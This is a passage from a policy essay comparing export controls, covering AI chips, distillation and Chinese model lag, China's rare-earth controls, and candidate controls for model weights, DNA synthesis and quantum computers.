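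Old stock has also delayed the effect of the controls. Huawei made many of its 2024 and 2025 chips with processors bought from TSMC through a front company and with the stockpiled Korean memory. The models of 2026 therefore reflect chips and parts that China acquired before some of the controls existed, as well as those it obtained later by evading them. A shortage that began in 2025 could take several years to affect the models fully.

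### Shortages in serving users

A developer with few chips can still train a strong model by using a larger share of them for training. Suppose an American company has 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 to train its next model, while a Chinese company has 10,000 and uses 5,000. The American company has ten times as many chips but uses only twice as many for training. It has 90,000 left for experiments and users, while the Chinese company has 5,000. The gap would limit how many people could use the Chinese model, and how much they could use it, before it affected benchmark scores.

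There is good evidence of such shortages. In November 2026 DeepSeek began cutting off long conversations for people who did not pay, and users reported daily limits and a cap on message length (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a new cluster of 100,000 domestic chips in Zhengzhou. If the cluster only served users, it could meet 5 to 10 percent of China's demand, so China would need 10 to 20 such clusters to serve its current users, not counting any used for training.

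Serving users also takes chips away from research. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' demand took most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to the next generation of models. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes Chinese technology leaders lowering expectations that month.

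Companies can ease the conflict by giving each job the chips that suit it. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips to serve users and keep their Nvidia chips for training. A larger supply of Huawei chips could then free more Nvidia chips for training. In 2025, however, DeepSeek was still producing most of its output on Western hardware, according to SemiAnalysis.

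### Learning from rivals' models

Chinese developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The American company that developed the more capable model has already paid for the experiments and training behind those answers. Distillation is faster than the Soviet copying of chips was, because anyone with access to a model can collect its answers within days of its release, without needing a factory. Distillation would help explain why Chinese models follow the best American ones so closely without passing them.

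OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to stop the practice, which provides a rough test of how much it mattered. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th. A person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The new limits on rented chips were only a week old by then, so they can hardly have caused much of the delay. The evidence is thin because it comes from one anonymous source and large models are often late for other reasons.

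The limits on renting could have a larger effect in 2027. The same person said the limits may delay Z.AI's release to the first quarter or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

Such a change would show clearly in the lag. Suppose every new Moonshot model is two months behind the best closed model when it comes out. If Moonshot released a model every six months, its lag would grow from two months to eight before the next release, averaging five. If it released one every year, the lag would grow to fourteen months, averaging eight. Other Chinese developers' releases would fill some of the gaps, unless those developers had lost their chips too. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag of Chinese models at up to nine months.

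## China's controls on rare earths and other minerals

China has its own export controls, including on minerals that other countries depend on it to supply. Its strongest controls cover rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Permanent magnets account for about 95 percent of rare earth use by value, and manufacturers need them for electric cars, wind turbines, missiles and data centres.

### Why refining matters more than ore

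Rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust, and Australia and the United States both mine them. Separating them is the hard part, because they occur together and are chemically alike. Refiners dissolve them and mix the solution with a solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. If each pass raised the ratio of the wanted element to the unwanted one by 50 percent, a refiner would need about 17 passes to turn an equal mixture into a product 99.9 percent pure. With a 10 percent increase per pass, it would take more than 70.

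The figures below cover the four main magnet elements and come from the International Energy Agency's analysis *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*.

| Stage | China's share of world output, 2024 | Share of demand outside China that existing plants there could meet in 2035, with planned expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | About 50% |
| Refining | 91% | 25% |
| Magnets | 94% | Well below 20% |

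Of every 100 tonnes mined worldwide, 40 came from outside China, but refineries outside China handled only 9. At least 31 of those 40 tonnes therefore went to China for refining. A new mine elsewhere does little for a buyer's security if its ore still has to be refined in China.

Building refineries and magnet plants elsewhere is difficult partly because China also dominates the supply of equipment for them. For one process that improves magnets, the IEA found only one equipment supplier outside China, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

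China has a similar hold on other minerals. It is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals the IEA studied, with an average share of 70 percent. Several of the minor ones, such as germanium, are by-products of smelting common metals. Smelters outside China were running below 70 percent of capacity by 2025, and if they close, they will stop producing these by-products too.

These controls cost the seller much less than chip controls do, because the rare-earth market is small. Rare earths are also a tiny part of the buyer's costs. The IEA calculates that if rare-earth prices tripled, a car would cost only 0.1 percent more. Carmakers therefore had little reason to pay for a second supplier, even though they could not finish a car without rare-earth magnets.

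### Japan after the 2010 cut-off

In September 2010 Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain whose boat had collided with its patrol ships near islands that both countries claim. Rare-earth shipments from China to Japan then stopped for about two months. Beijing denied ordering an embargo. It had already been cutting export quotas for all foreign buyers, so it is hard to tell how far it singled out Japan. World prices rose as much as tenfold. The World Trade Organization ruled against the quotas in 2014, and China dropped them in 2015.

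Japan had been buying almost all its rare earths from China. To reduce this dependence, a trade ministry official named Terazawa put together a package of just over $1 billion, though critics told him he was asking for far too much (The New York Times, *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China*). Japan lent money to Lynas, an Australian mining company, and built up stockpiles (World Economic Forum, *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue*, 2023).

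Lynas nearly failed when prices fell back. The news site Quartz reports that Japan eased the terms of its loans in 2016 to keep the company from collapsing, and changed them again in 2019 to secure priority supply until 2038. Any new supplier attracted by high prices under an export control runs the same risk, because the controlling country can lift the control and sell below the newcomer's costs. The IEA estimates that refining and similar projects outside the dominant supplier country cost about 50 percent more to run.

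By about 2018, China supplied roughly 60 percent of Japan's rare earths, according to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's *Japan's new international resource strategy to secure rare metals*. Japan had also cut its total demand to 30 percent below the 2010 level. If China supplied 90 percent of Japan's rare earths in 2010, then on these rough figures Japan's purchases from China fell by more than half, from 90 tonnes to about 42 for every 100 tonnes of total demand in 2010.

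Japan was more vulnerable in heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets withstand heat, than the overall figure suggests, because Lynas mostly produced the lighter elements. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan. Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026) links to a report that Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell by 82 percent in the first half of the year. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in stressing Japan's dependence, but a fall close to that size would mean that after fifteen years of diversification, Japan still depended on China for the element it could least easily replace.

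### From gallium licences to control over foreign goods

China's recent controls have come soon after foreign ones. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its limits on chipmaking equipment, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, which are used in radar chips, infrared lenses and optical fibre. In December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and all dual-use exports to the American military.

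In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring licences for seven heavy and medium rare earths and the magnets that contain them. China still allowed exports, but it granted licences slowly, and exports fell sharply in April and May. Some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere temporarily cut production or closed plants. China then granted more licences, and exports recovered.

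The rule that China announced on 9 October 2025 went much further. It added five more rare earths, along with processing equipment and technology, and it claimed authority over goods made abroad. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to sell a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value, or if its maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology. A $500 motor would have needed a licence if it contained 50 cents' worth of Chinese rare earths. The usual American threshold is 25 percent. The technology clause closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule.

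The part of the controls covering goods made abroad was due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended it before then, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. Chinese officials could not have inspected every motor in a German factory, but they could have refused the factory its next shipment of magnets, much as the US government threatens data-centre operators with the loss of future chips.

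The IEA estimates that full use of these controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That is close to a worst case, because it counts the full sales value of cars, aircraft and computers, and a factory that waits two months for a licence may sell most of its cars later.

### Prices and new plants outside China

By April 2026, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. The difference puts European magnet makers at a disadvantage to their Chinese competitors. It gives manufacturers a reason to move to China, but it also rewards anyone who can produce the materials elsewhere.

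Magnets made outside China still sold at a premium after Chinese exports recovered. Buyers paid more to protect themselves against losing supply, as Chinese chipmakers did when they turned to domestic tools.

New capacity has started to appear outside China. Lynas produced its first dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025, and magnet plants opened in the United States and Estonia the same year. China's share of rare-earth refining fell slightly, while refining of most other minerals became more concentrated. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, describes the new refining capacity as relatively small.

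New mining projects take about eight years on average, so one announced after the April 2025 controls would open around 2033. The IEA expects mines outside China to produce more than 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths in 2035 if companies complete the projects they have announced. Refineries outside China could process fewer than 40,000 tonnes, and magnet makers there could use only about 18,000.

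Meeting all the demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, or $6 billion a year. A complete cut-off lasting a year would cause an estimated loss of $6.5 trillion, so the investment would pay off if the annual chance of one were above roughly one in a thousand. If the true loss were a tenth as large, the threshold would be about one in a hundred. This calculation excludes the higher running costs of the new plants. But after China's restrictions in 2010 and 2025, few governments would put the risk that low.

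China has also pressured the companies building these plants. In June 2026 it restricted dual-use exports to ten American entities, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* calls the move a reply to Washington's expansion of its list of Chinese military companies two weeks earlier. It judges the effect on China's magnet exports largely symbolic, but expects higher costs and delays for American rare-earth projects. In July China cut off 14 European entities, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, a day after the EU put 14 mainland Chinese and Hong Kong companies on a sanctions list (Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026)).

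### How chips and minerals entered the same negotiation

In May 2025 the United States and China agreed to a tariff truce, but the United States soon accused China of holding back rare-earth licences it had promised. At the end of the month, the United States told the leading makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. At talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences, and the United States lifted the software limits in early July. Later that month, the United States also agreed to allow sales of the H20 chip, a step officials described as part of the same bargain.

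The pattern repeated in the autumn. At the end of September, Washington extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Until then, a listed firm could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. China issued its October rule less than two weeks later. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, and in November each side suspended its new rule for a year.

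Both suspensions now run to 10 January 2027. China announced its two-month extension on 9 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American one took effect the same day, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). In early December 2026 the main measures stood as follows:

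| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | In force |
| Chinese controls on five more rare earths, processing equipment and foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese export ban on 16 American entities (April 2025) | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States (December 2024) | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
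| Chinese ban on dual-use goods for the American military (December 2024) | In force |
| American extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries (September 2025) | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

The truce did not stop Washington from adding controls. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, it announced the new limits on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Beijing objected strongly (Ganglani, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, 2026), but on 24 November it extended its suspension of the gallium ban (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). The two sides' controls are linked, but a new control by one side does not automatically lead the other to reinstate an old one. The leaders left the wider dispute over export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as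 trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

### Should governments trade controls away?

Critics of these deals argue that a control loses its force as a security measure once it can be traded away in negotiations. If the H20 was too dangerous to sell to China in April 2025, they say, getting magnets in return did not make it safe in July. It is also harder for Washington to defend asking the Dutch government, an ally, to give up ASML's Chinese sales for the sake of security if Washington will relax its own limits for a better trade deal.

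When the United States trades controls away in a deal, China also learns that it can use a choke point of its own to get controls lifted. The number of mineral product categories under Chinese export control has tripled since 2023. China began adding them before any of these deals, but the deals gave Beijing good reason to continue. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that Chinese experts, for their part, urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage.

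One can reply that bargaining is a legitimate use of a control because governments have more than one security interest. A country that cannot get dysprosium will struggle to build missiles and fighter jets, so giving up a weak control to secure its supply could leave it safer overall. The target also has no reason to make concessions if the control will stay regardless. The nuclear treaty provides such a reason by rewarding restraint, which CoCom did not do.

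This defence works well for the design-software limits. Washington imposed them during a dispute over licences and lifted them when the dispute eased, so they were probably leverage from the start. It could also impose them again, and Chinese firms would soon feel the loss of updates and support. The defence is weaker for the H20, which Washington had restricted on security grounds and could not take back once the chips had shipped. Beijing discouraged H20 purchases, which limited the damage.

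Suspending the Entity List extension is harder to justify. That rule closed a known loophole, and each month without it gives listed firms more time to buy through their subsidiaries. In return, the United States got a pause that China can end just as quickly. But neither government has given up its most important controls. China still cannot buy EUV machines or Nvidia's best chips, and American firms still need Chinese licences for dysprosium.

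The truce's value to Washington depends on how buyers use the time. By 10 January 2027 the truce will have lasted 14 months, so a manufacturer that bought 50 percent more magnets than it needed throughout would have seven months' supply in stock. The IEA estimates that holding a year's worth of exposed imports would cost all countries outside China a net total of about $200 million a year. But Chinese officials approve each shipment of the seven elements that require a licence, so they can see who is stockpiling and refuse the extra orders.

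## Why some controls held and others failed

The table compares nine controls on six properties that might explain their results. "Outside suppliers" are those that the control did not reach.

| Control | Object or copyable knowledge | Outside suppliers | Can buyers combine small units? | Time to build a substitute | Agreement among suppliers | Can anyone check the use? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
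| Soviet electronics | Both | Few | Rarely | Years, for each new generation | Broad, with many exceptions | Hardly | The Soviet lag lasted, for several reasons |
| Supercomputers | Object | Few makers, many resellers | Yes | Short, for a cluster | Weak | Hardly | Limits rose until they stopped little |
| Encryption | Knowledge | Many | No need | None | From 1998, with little effect | No | Mostly withdrawn in 2000 |
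| Satellites | Object | Several | No | Years | None | Largely | Withdrawn in 2014, except for China |
| Uranium enrichment | Both | A black market | Yes | Disputed; 19 years in Iran | Broad | Yes, at declared plants | Slowed a few countries; most never tried |
| EUV lithography | Object | None | No | Over 7 years so far | Yes | No need under a full ban | Has held since 2019 |
| DUV and other chip tools | Object | Few | Yes, by repeating exposures | Years, less for older tools | Partial and late | Hardly | China makes advanced chips, but few and at high cost |
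| AI chips | Object | Few, and weaker | Yes | Years | Mostly US law alone | Hardly | Far less computing power; models lag by months |
| Chinese rare earths | Object | Few | Yes | About 8 years for a mine | One country | Partly | Quick shortages, slow diversification |

Each property explains some of these results, and each has at least one exception.

### Machines that need their makers

Encryption fits the view that governments can control objects but not knowledge. Satellites are an exception because European firms could build their own, even though nobody can copy a satellite. Centrifuges are a different kind of exception because Khan copied the drawings, but his customers still needed thousands of precise parts.

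Some objects are also easier to control than others. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* points out that chipmaking tools are heavy, come in small lots and are hard to transport, install and maintain. Firms make chips by the million, and smugglers can hide them easily. Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make about two million processor dies for its AI chips. Nobody could order EUV machines that way, and a buyer who got one would still need ASML to keep it running.

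CSIS says that Cold War controls were easier to enforce because the goods were large and slow to change. That description fits its own example, aircraft engines, but not chips, which were small and improving fast. The Soviet Union stayed behind in chips anyway.

### One supplier or one government

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to compare suppliers' dominance across the AI industry. The index is the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 (100²) and four equal suppliers score 2,500 (4 × 25²). American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The suppliers in the table are firms, except for gallium and rare earths, where they are countries.

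| Market | Index |
|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 |
| Gallium production | About 9,800 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| Use of leading AI models | About 1,150 |

EUV lithography has the highest possible score, and the control on it has held best. High-bandwidth memory scores less than half as much, yet a shortage of it limits Huawei's output. The lower score reflects competition among three firms, but a control depends more on how many governments have to act. American rules covered all three leading memory makers, two of them in South Korea. The control on supercomputers failed even though only American and Japanese firms led that market.

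Agreement among governments would probably have saved the satellite rule, but it came too late for encryption. For AI chips, Washington has relied mostly on its own foreign direct product rule. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, none of Washington's partners has a similar rule, and South Korean firms cut chip exports to China to comply with American rules, although no Korean law required it. One government's law can therefore take the place of an agreement if it covers every supplier, but only while those suppliers need that government's technology.

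### Combining units and finding substitutes

Buyers got around the supercomputer limits by clustering smaller computers, but a control can still work when buyers can combine small units. Centrifuges work only in combination, and the controls on enrichment have lasted more than fifty years. Inspectors measure what a whole plant produces, so adding machines does not get around the limit.

Buyers can combine AI chips too. An expert quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* thought a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. That estimate is probably too high, since the two chips have the same processing power. But even needing three times as many chips would not stop a rich company that could buy as many as it liked. China's difficulty since 2023 has been getting enough good chips, and linking them does not solve that.

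The time a target needs to build a substitute explains more of the results. *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026), an essay on sanctions and export controls, contrasts rare earths with medical masks. In January 2020 the United States bought about three quarters of its masks from China, and shops ran out when China kept its masks at home. American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year, whereas a rare-earth mine takes most of a decade to develop.

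*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) also counts inventories and the time customers need to approve a new product. As a rough sum:

*time exposed = time to build + time to approve − supply in stock*

A magnet plant might take three years to build, and carmakers might need another year to approve its magnets. If they hold a year's stock, a cut-off would leave them short for three years.

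China's AI models are the exception, only three to ten months behind even though China needs years to match Nvidia's chips. Developers kept up by renting, smuggling and stockpiling chips and by learning from rivals' models. Similarly, India could not build the best American supercomputer, but it could do most of the same jobs with a cluster of computers. Whether a control holds depends on how soon the target can get something good enough for its purpose, which may be a different product.

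### When checking use matters

Uranium enrichment is the only case in which outsiders can measure whether a buyer is keeping its promise, and civil trade largely continued there. Nobody could measure this for supercomputers, and the separate limit for civilian buyers broke down.

In the other cases, checking was neither necessary nor sufficient for a control to hold. The EUV ban has held without it because China is barred from having the machines for any purpose. The satellite rule failed even though satellites are easy to track. Checking matters when a government wants the target to have the technology for some purposes, so it affects how much permitted use continues more than whether the control holds.

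### How the speed of the frontier changes a control

If the best product keeps doubling in performance, a target that stays a fixed number of years behind has this disadvantage:

*performance gap = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)*

A five-year delay leaves the target behind by a factor of 5.7 if performance doubles every two years, but by a factor of only 1.2 if it doubles every twenty. Delaying a chip industry by five years therefore achieves much more than delaying a tank factory by the same amount.

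The same speed works against a fixed threshold:

*years until ordinary goods reach the limit = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ ordinary performance)*

In 1998 an ordinary personal computer rated 408 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), and the export limit for civilian buyers in China was 7,000. If performance doubled every 18 months, ordinary computers would reach that limit after 4.1 doublings, or about six years, in 2004. New desktops that year rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

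A government can avoid restricting ordinary goods by raising the performance limit on exports. This preserves its lead over the target country but lets that country buy more powerful technology each year. That works if the danger lies in falling behind a rival, but not if it begins at a fixed level, such as the 10,000 MTOPS that American officials thought would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. AI poses both dangers. A country can fall behind in its share of the world's computing power, and a model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous no matter how much better the best model is.

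### Do choke points wear out with use?

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains where choke points come from. Firms looking for efficiency send their business through a few central hubs, such as SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. A government with legal power over a hub, and agencies able to use that power, can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or cut an opponent off (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT. The United States could also watch internet traffic, but it lacked the institutions to make companies cut other countries off. The oil market has no single point of control because it has too many sellers.

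The theory fits export controls imperfectly. Banks stay with SWIFT because other banks use it, so a rival system would have to attract many of them at once. Nvidia's software has a similar advantage. EUV machines have much less of this advantage, since chipmakers buy from ASML mainly because nobody else can make the machines. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that run them. A rival to that kind of hub has to solve an engineering problem, which may be very hard, but it does not have to persuade the whole world to switch at once.

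Farrell and Newman expected heavy use to weaken these hubs, because countries stay only while they gain more than they lose. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, agrees that overuse puts a hub's position at risk, and expects technologies with huge fixed costs to last longest. He also thinks choke points make governments more likely to attempt coercion but not more likely to succeed. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) is more sceptical, arguing that "chokepoint" has no clear definition and that managers in the chip industry doubt any technical secret can protect a company for long.

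Rare earths provide the longest record of how export controls weaken over time. *Market structure and economic sanctions* (Gholz and Hughes, 2021) treats China's 2010 cut-off as a best case for economic pressure and finds that buyers adjusted in ways that kept the cost low. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* finds that the restrictions spurred innovation in foreign industries that use rare earths, possibly enough to leave them better off. Drezner concluded in 2020 that the episode had weakened China's power to coerce. But in 2025, Chinese export licensing closed car plants on several continents, because buyers had adapted to the 2010 shortage without building enough refineries and magnet plants to withstand another.

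In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) predicts that rare-earth leverage will run out while chip leverage will keep being renewed. The methods for separating rare earths are decades old, so a newcomer has to master them only once, whereas a chipmaker has to catch up again with every generation. The reasoning is sound, but his timing looks doubtful. Japan still depended on China for dysprosium after fifteen years, although Camba does expect heavy elements such as dysprosium to take longer. He also expected a lack of substitutes to make it hard for Beijing to keep American chips out, but Beijing then kept out most H200s for most of 2026.

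The Internet Governance Project, a group critical of the controls, argues that any country using a choke point inevitably shrinks its own market. It reports that America's share of China's chipmaking equipment imports fell from 23 to 9 percent in ten years. But China's total imports of this equipment grew almost fivefold, to $51.1 billion. On these figures, imports from the United States rose from about $2.4 billion to $4.6 billion, and American firms shipped much more from Singapore and Malaysia. The market may shrink from now on, because since December 2025 Chinese factories that want approval for new capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment at home.

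The dollar has lost even less of its power as a sanctions tool. After Western sanctions on Russia in 2014, China built its own payment system, which now has about 1,700 member institutions. Yet *How to Fight an Economic War* reports that the dollar's share of international payments rose in the three years after the G7 countries froze Russia's reserves in 2022. The other main currencies lost share because their governments had joined the freeze, so switching to them offered no protection.

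These cases suggest that using a choke point gives others a reason to replace it, and that how fast they succeed depends on how hard it is to replace. European firms needed less than ten years to build satellites without American parts. China has had strong reasons to build an EUV machine for seven years and has a prototype.

Even partial replacement can greatly weaken a control. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, estimate that a country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply. Suppose buyers need 100 tonnes of a metal and one country makes all of it. If others learn to make 10 tonnes, that country still has 90 percent of the market, but if it cuts off supply, buyers can use the other 10 tonnes for their most important needs, such as missiles and medical scanners.

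A later version by Clayton and colleagues finds that a dominant country can gain by committing to limit its coercion, so that others feel safe depending on it. The United States would struggle to make that commitment believable. According to *How to Fight an Economic War*, every American president this century has imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of the one before.

Chinese firms stockpiled memory before the December 2024 chip controls, so the shortage became serious only in 2026. *Hard Then, Harder Now* holds that choke points work best in the short term, before the target adapts. But a control that the target expects may have little effect at first, its greatest effect once stockpiles run down, and less again once substitutes arrive.

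### How much nine cases can support

Six yes-or-no properties can combine in 64 ways, and there are only nine cases, so many explanations would fit. The cases also overlap. The limits on AI chips work partly because the limits on chipmaking tools keep Huawei's output low, and both sets of limits have the same target.

The best-supported conclusion is that a control fails when the target can get something good enough elsewhere. This happened with encryption, satellites, supercomputers and the 1962 embargo on pipe. Two cases, supercomputers and AI chips, show that limiting each unit achieves little without also limiting the total.

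Only the controls on uranium enrichment show that inspection can keep civil trade going while denying a military use, and nobody has found an equally good way to inspect computing. The EUV controls are the only ones that have kept a machine from a rich and capable rival for years. That may not last, since China's 2015 roadmap called for Chinese firms to supply EUV machines before 2030. The limits on rented chips are weeks old, and China's wider rare-earth rules never took effect, so neither has a result yet.

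## Which measures would work for other technologies

A government that wants to control a new technology can borrow five measures from these cases. Each depends on a fact about the technology that stricter rules cannot change.

### What each measure needs

Controlling production equipment works when nobody can make the product without a machine that few suppliers can build, as with EUV lithography. Older and general-purpose machines must also be inadequate for making the product, because the target usually has those already.

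A threshold with scheduled revision needs a number that a seller can work out before a sale and that tracks the danger. Officials could then revise it by formula instead of relying on an industry forecast, as they did in 2002:

*limit = performance of the best product today ÷ 2^(intended lag ÷ doubling time)*

If performance doubles every two years and the government wants a three-year lag, the limit is 35 percent of the best product's performance. The limit has to stop rising at any level where the product becomes dangerous in itself, so officials need to know where that level is.

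To enforce a limit on combined capacity, someone must be able to count the units and find out who uses them together. The limit works best when the dangerous task needs linked units, because otherwise a buyer can spread them over many sites.

Offering access in exchange for inspection works only if the buyer wants the goods more than the forbidden use. Inspectors must also be able to tell permitted use from forbidden use, and to discover a breach before the buyer completes the forbidden work. Nuclear inspectors can distinguish the two uses at declared plants, but centrifuges can enrich uranium for a weapon so quickly that inspectors have little time to discover a breach.

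Supplier checks on customers work only if an order reveals something about its purpose. Nearly every supplier must also take part, or buyers who are refused will go to one that does not.

| Measure | AI model weights | DNA synthesis | Quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production equipment | Works before training, through AI chips | Weak, because buyers can join short pieces | Partial, because designs need different parts |
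| Threshold with revision | Weak, because training effort is a poor guide to danger | Weak, for the same reason as equipment | Workable, but the danger level is uncertain |
| Combined capacity | Works for training, not for copies | Needs suppliers to share records | Hardly needed yet |
| Access for inspection | Possible at data centres, not for copies | Hard, because small laboratories are enough | Possible, because machines are few |
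| Customer checks | Work while the developer keeps the weights | The best fit | Work, because buyers are few |

### Model weights and the control that never took effect

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added model weights to the American control list under a new entry, 4E091. The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to certain weights produced abroad. BIS also warned American cloud companies to watch for customers with foreign parent companies who wanted to train such a model and take the weights away.

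An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The resulting weights might take up one or two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A licence requirement restrains companies that would apply for one, but it does little to stop a thief, and stolen weights, like encryption software, can be copied without limit.

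BIS exempted open-weight models because American export rules generally do not cover published information, and because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download something better. It was sensible to account for foreign availability, but doing so limited what the control could protect. The best open models now trail the best closed ones by three to ten months, so a buyer denied closed weights can usually get something similar within a year.

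The limit of 10²⁶ operations would also have become less effective over time. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 10²⁵ two years later and fall below the limit. Officials would have had to keep lowering the limit to catch equally dangerous models, whereas they had to raise limits on computer speed to spare ordinary products.

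Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but that month Jeffrey Kessler told staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) not to enforce it, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it.

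BIS now focuses on the computing power needed to produce a model's weights. A customer limited to 760 H100s, the threshold in the November rule, would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A limit on combined capacity suits this technology well because large training runs need linked chips.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The chips used for these systems can also train a language model, so the exemption depends on customers describing their work truthfully. The separate limits for civilian and military buyers of supercomputers had the same weakness.

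BIS also relies on checks by suppliers. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer is in certain countries, according to Morrison Foerster. This makes it harder to order chips through shell companies, as Huawei did from TSMC. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

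Developers can already let customers use a model without giving them its weights, by keeping the weights on their own computers and selling access. They can then check customers and cut off abusers. This fails if someone steals the weights, and a rival can still train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

### DNA synthesis: the order describes the product

Biologists order DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. Nearly all orders are for medicine or research, but a buyer could ask for part of a dangerous virus. Some laboratories make their own DNA on benchtop machines.

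The Australia Group, in which more than forty governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological goods, lists some machines that make DNA. Its entry covers automated machines designed to make strands longer than 1,500 bases (the units of DNA) with an error rate below 5 percent in a single run. The United States requires licences to export these machines and, since 2021, has also required them for the software that runs the machines.

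Joining shorter strands is routine laboratory work, so a limit on strand length has much the same weakness as the limit on each supercomputer. Many civilian laboratories also have good reasons to own the machines that make the strands.

Checking orders works better for synthetic DNA than for AI chips, because a DNA order contains the full sequence to be made, while a chip order does not show what the buyer will compute. The seller can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and ask the customer to explain a suspicious order. It can also screen customers in its own country, whom export controls do not cover.

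American policy has so far made screening a condition of public money. A White House framework issued in April 2024 told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen their orders. It asked companies to check stretches of 200 bases at first, and stretches of 50 from October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU.

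Under the American framework, a buyer without federal money could still go to a company that did not screen. Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen perfectly and a buyer approaches five at random. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. If 99 percent of suppliers screen, the chance rises to 95 percent. Shared records would also help, because one refusal would warn the other suppliers, as it does in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

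Screening is imperfect in practice. In a test that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The law therefore needs to test both whether companies screen and how well they do it.

### Quantum computers: controls ahead of the danger

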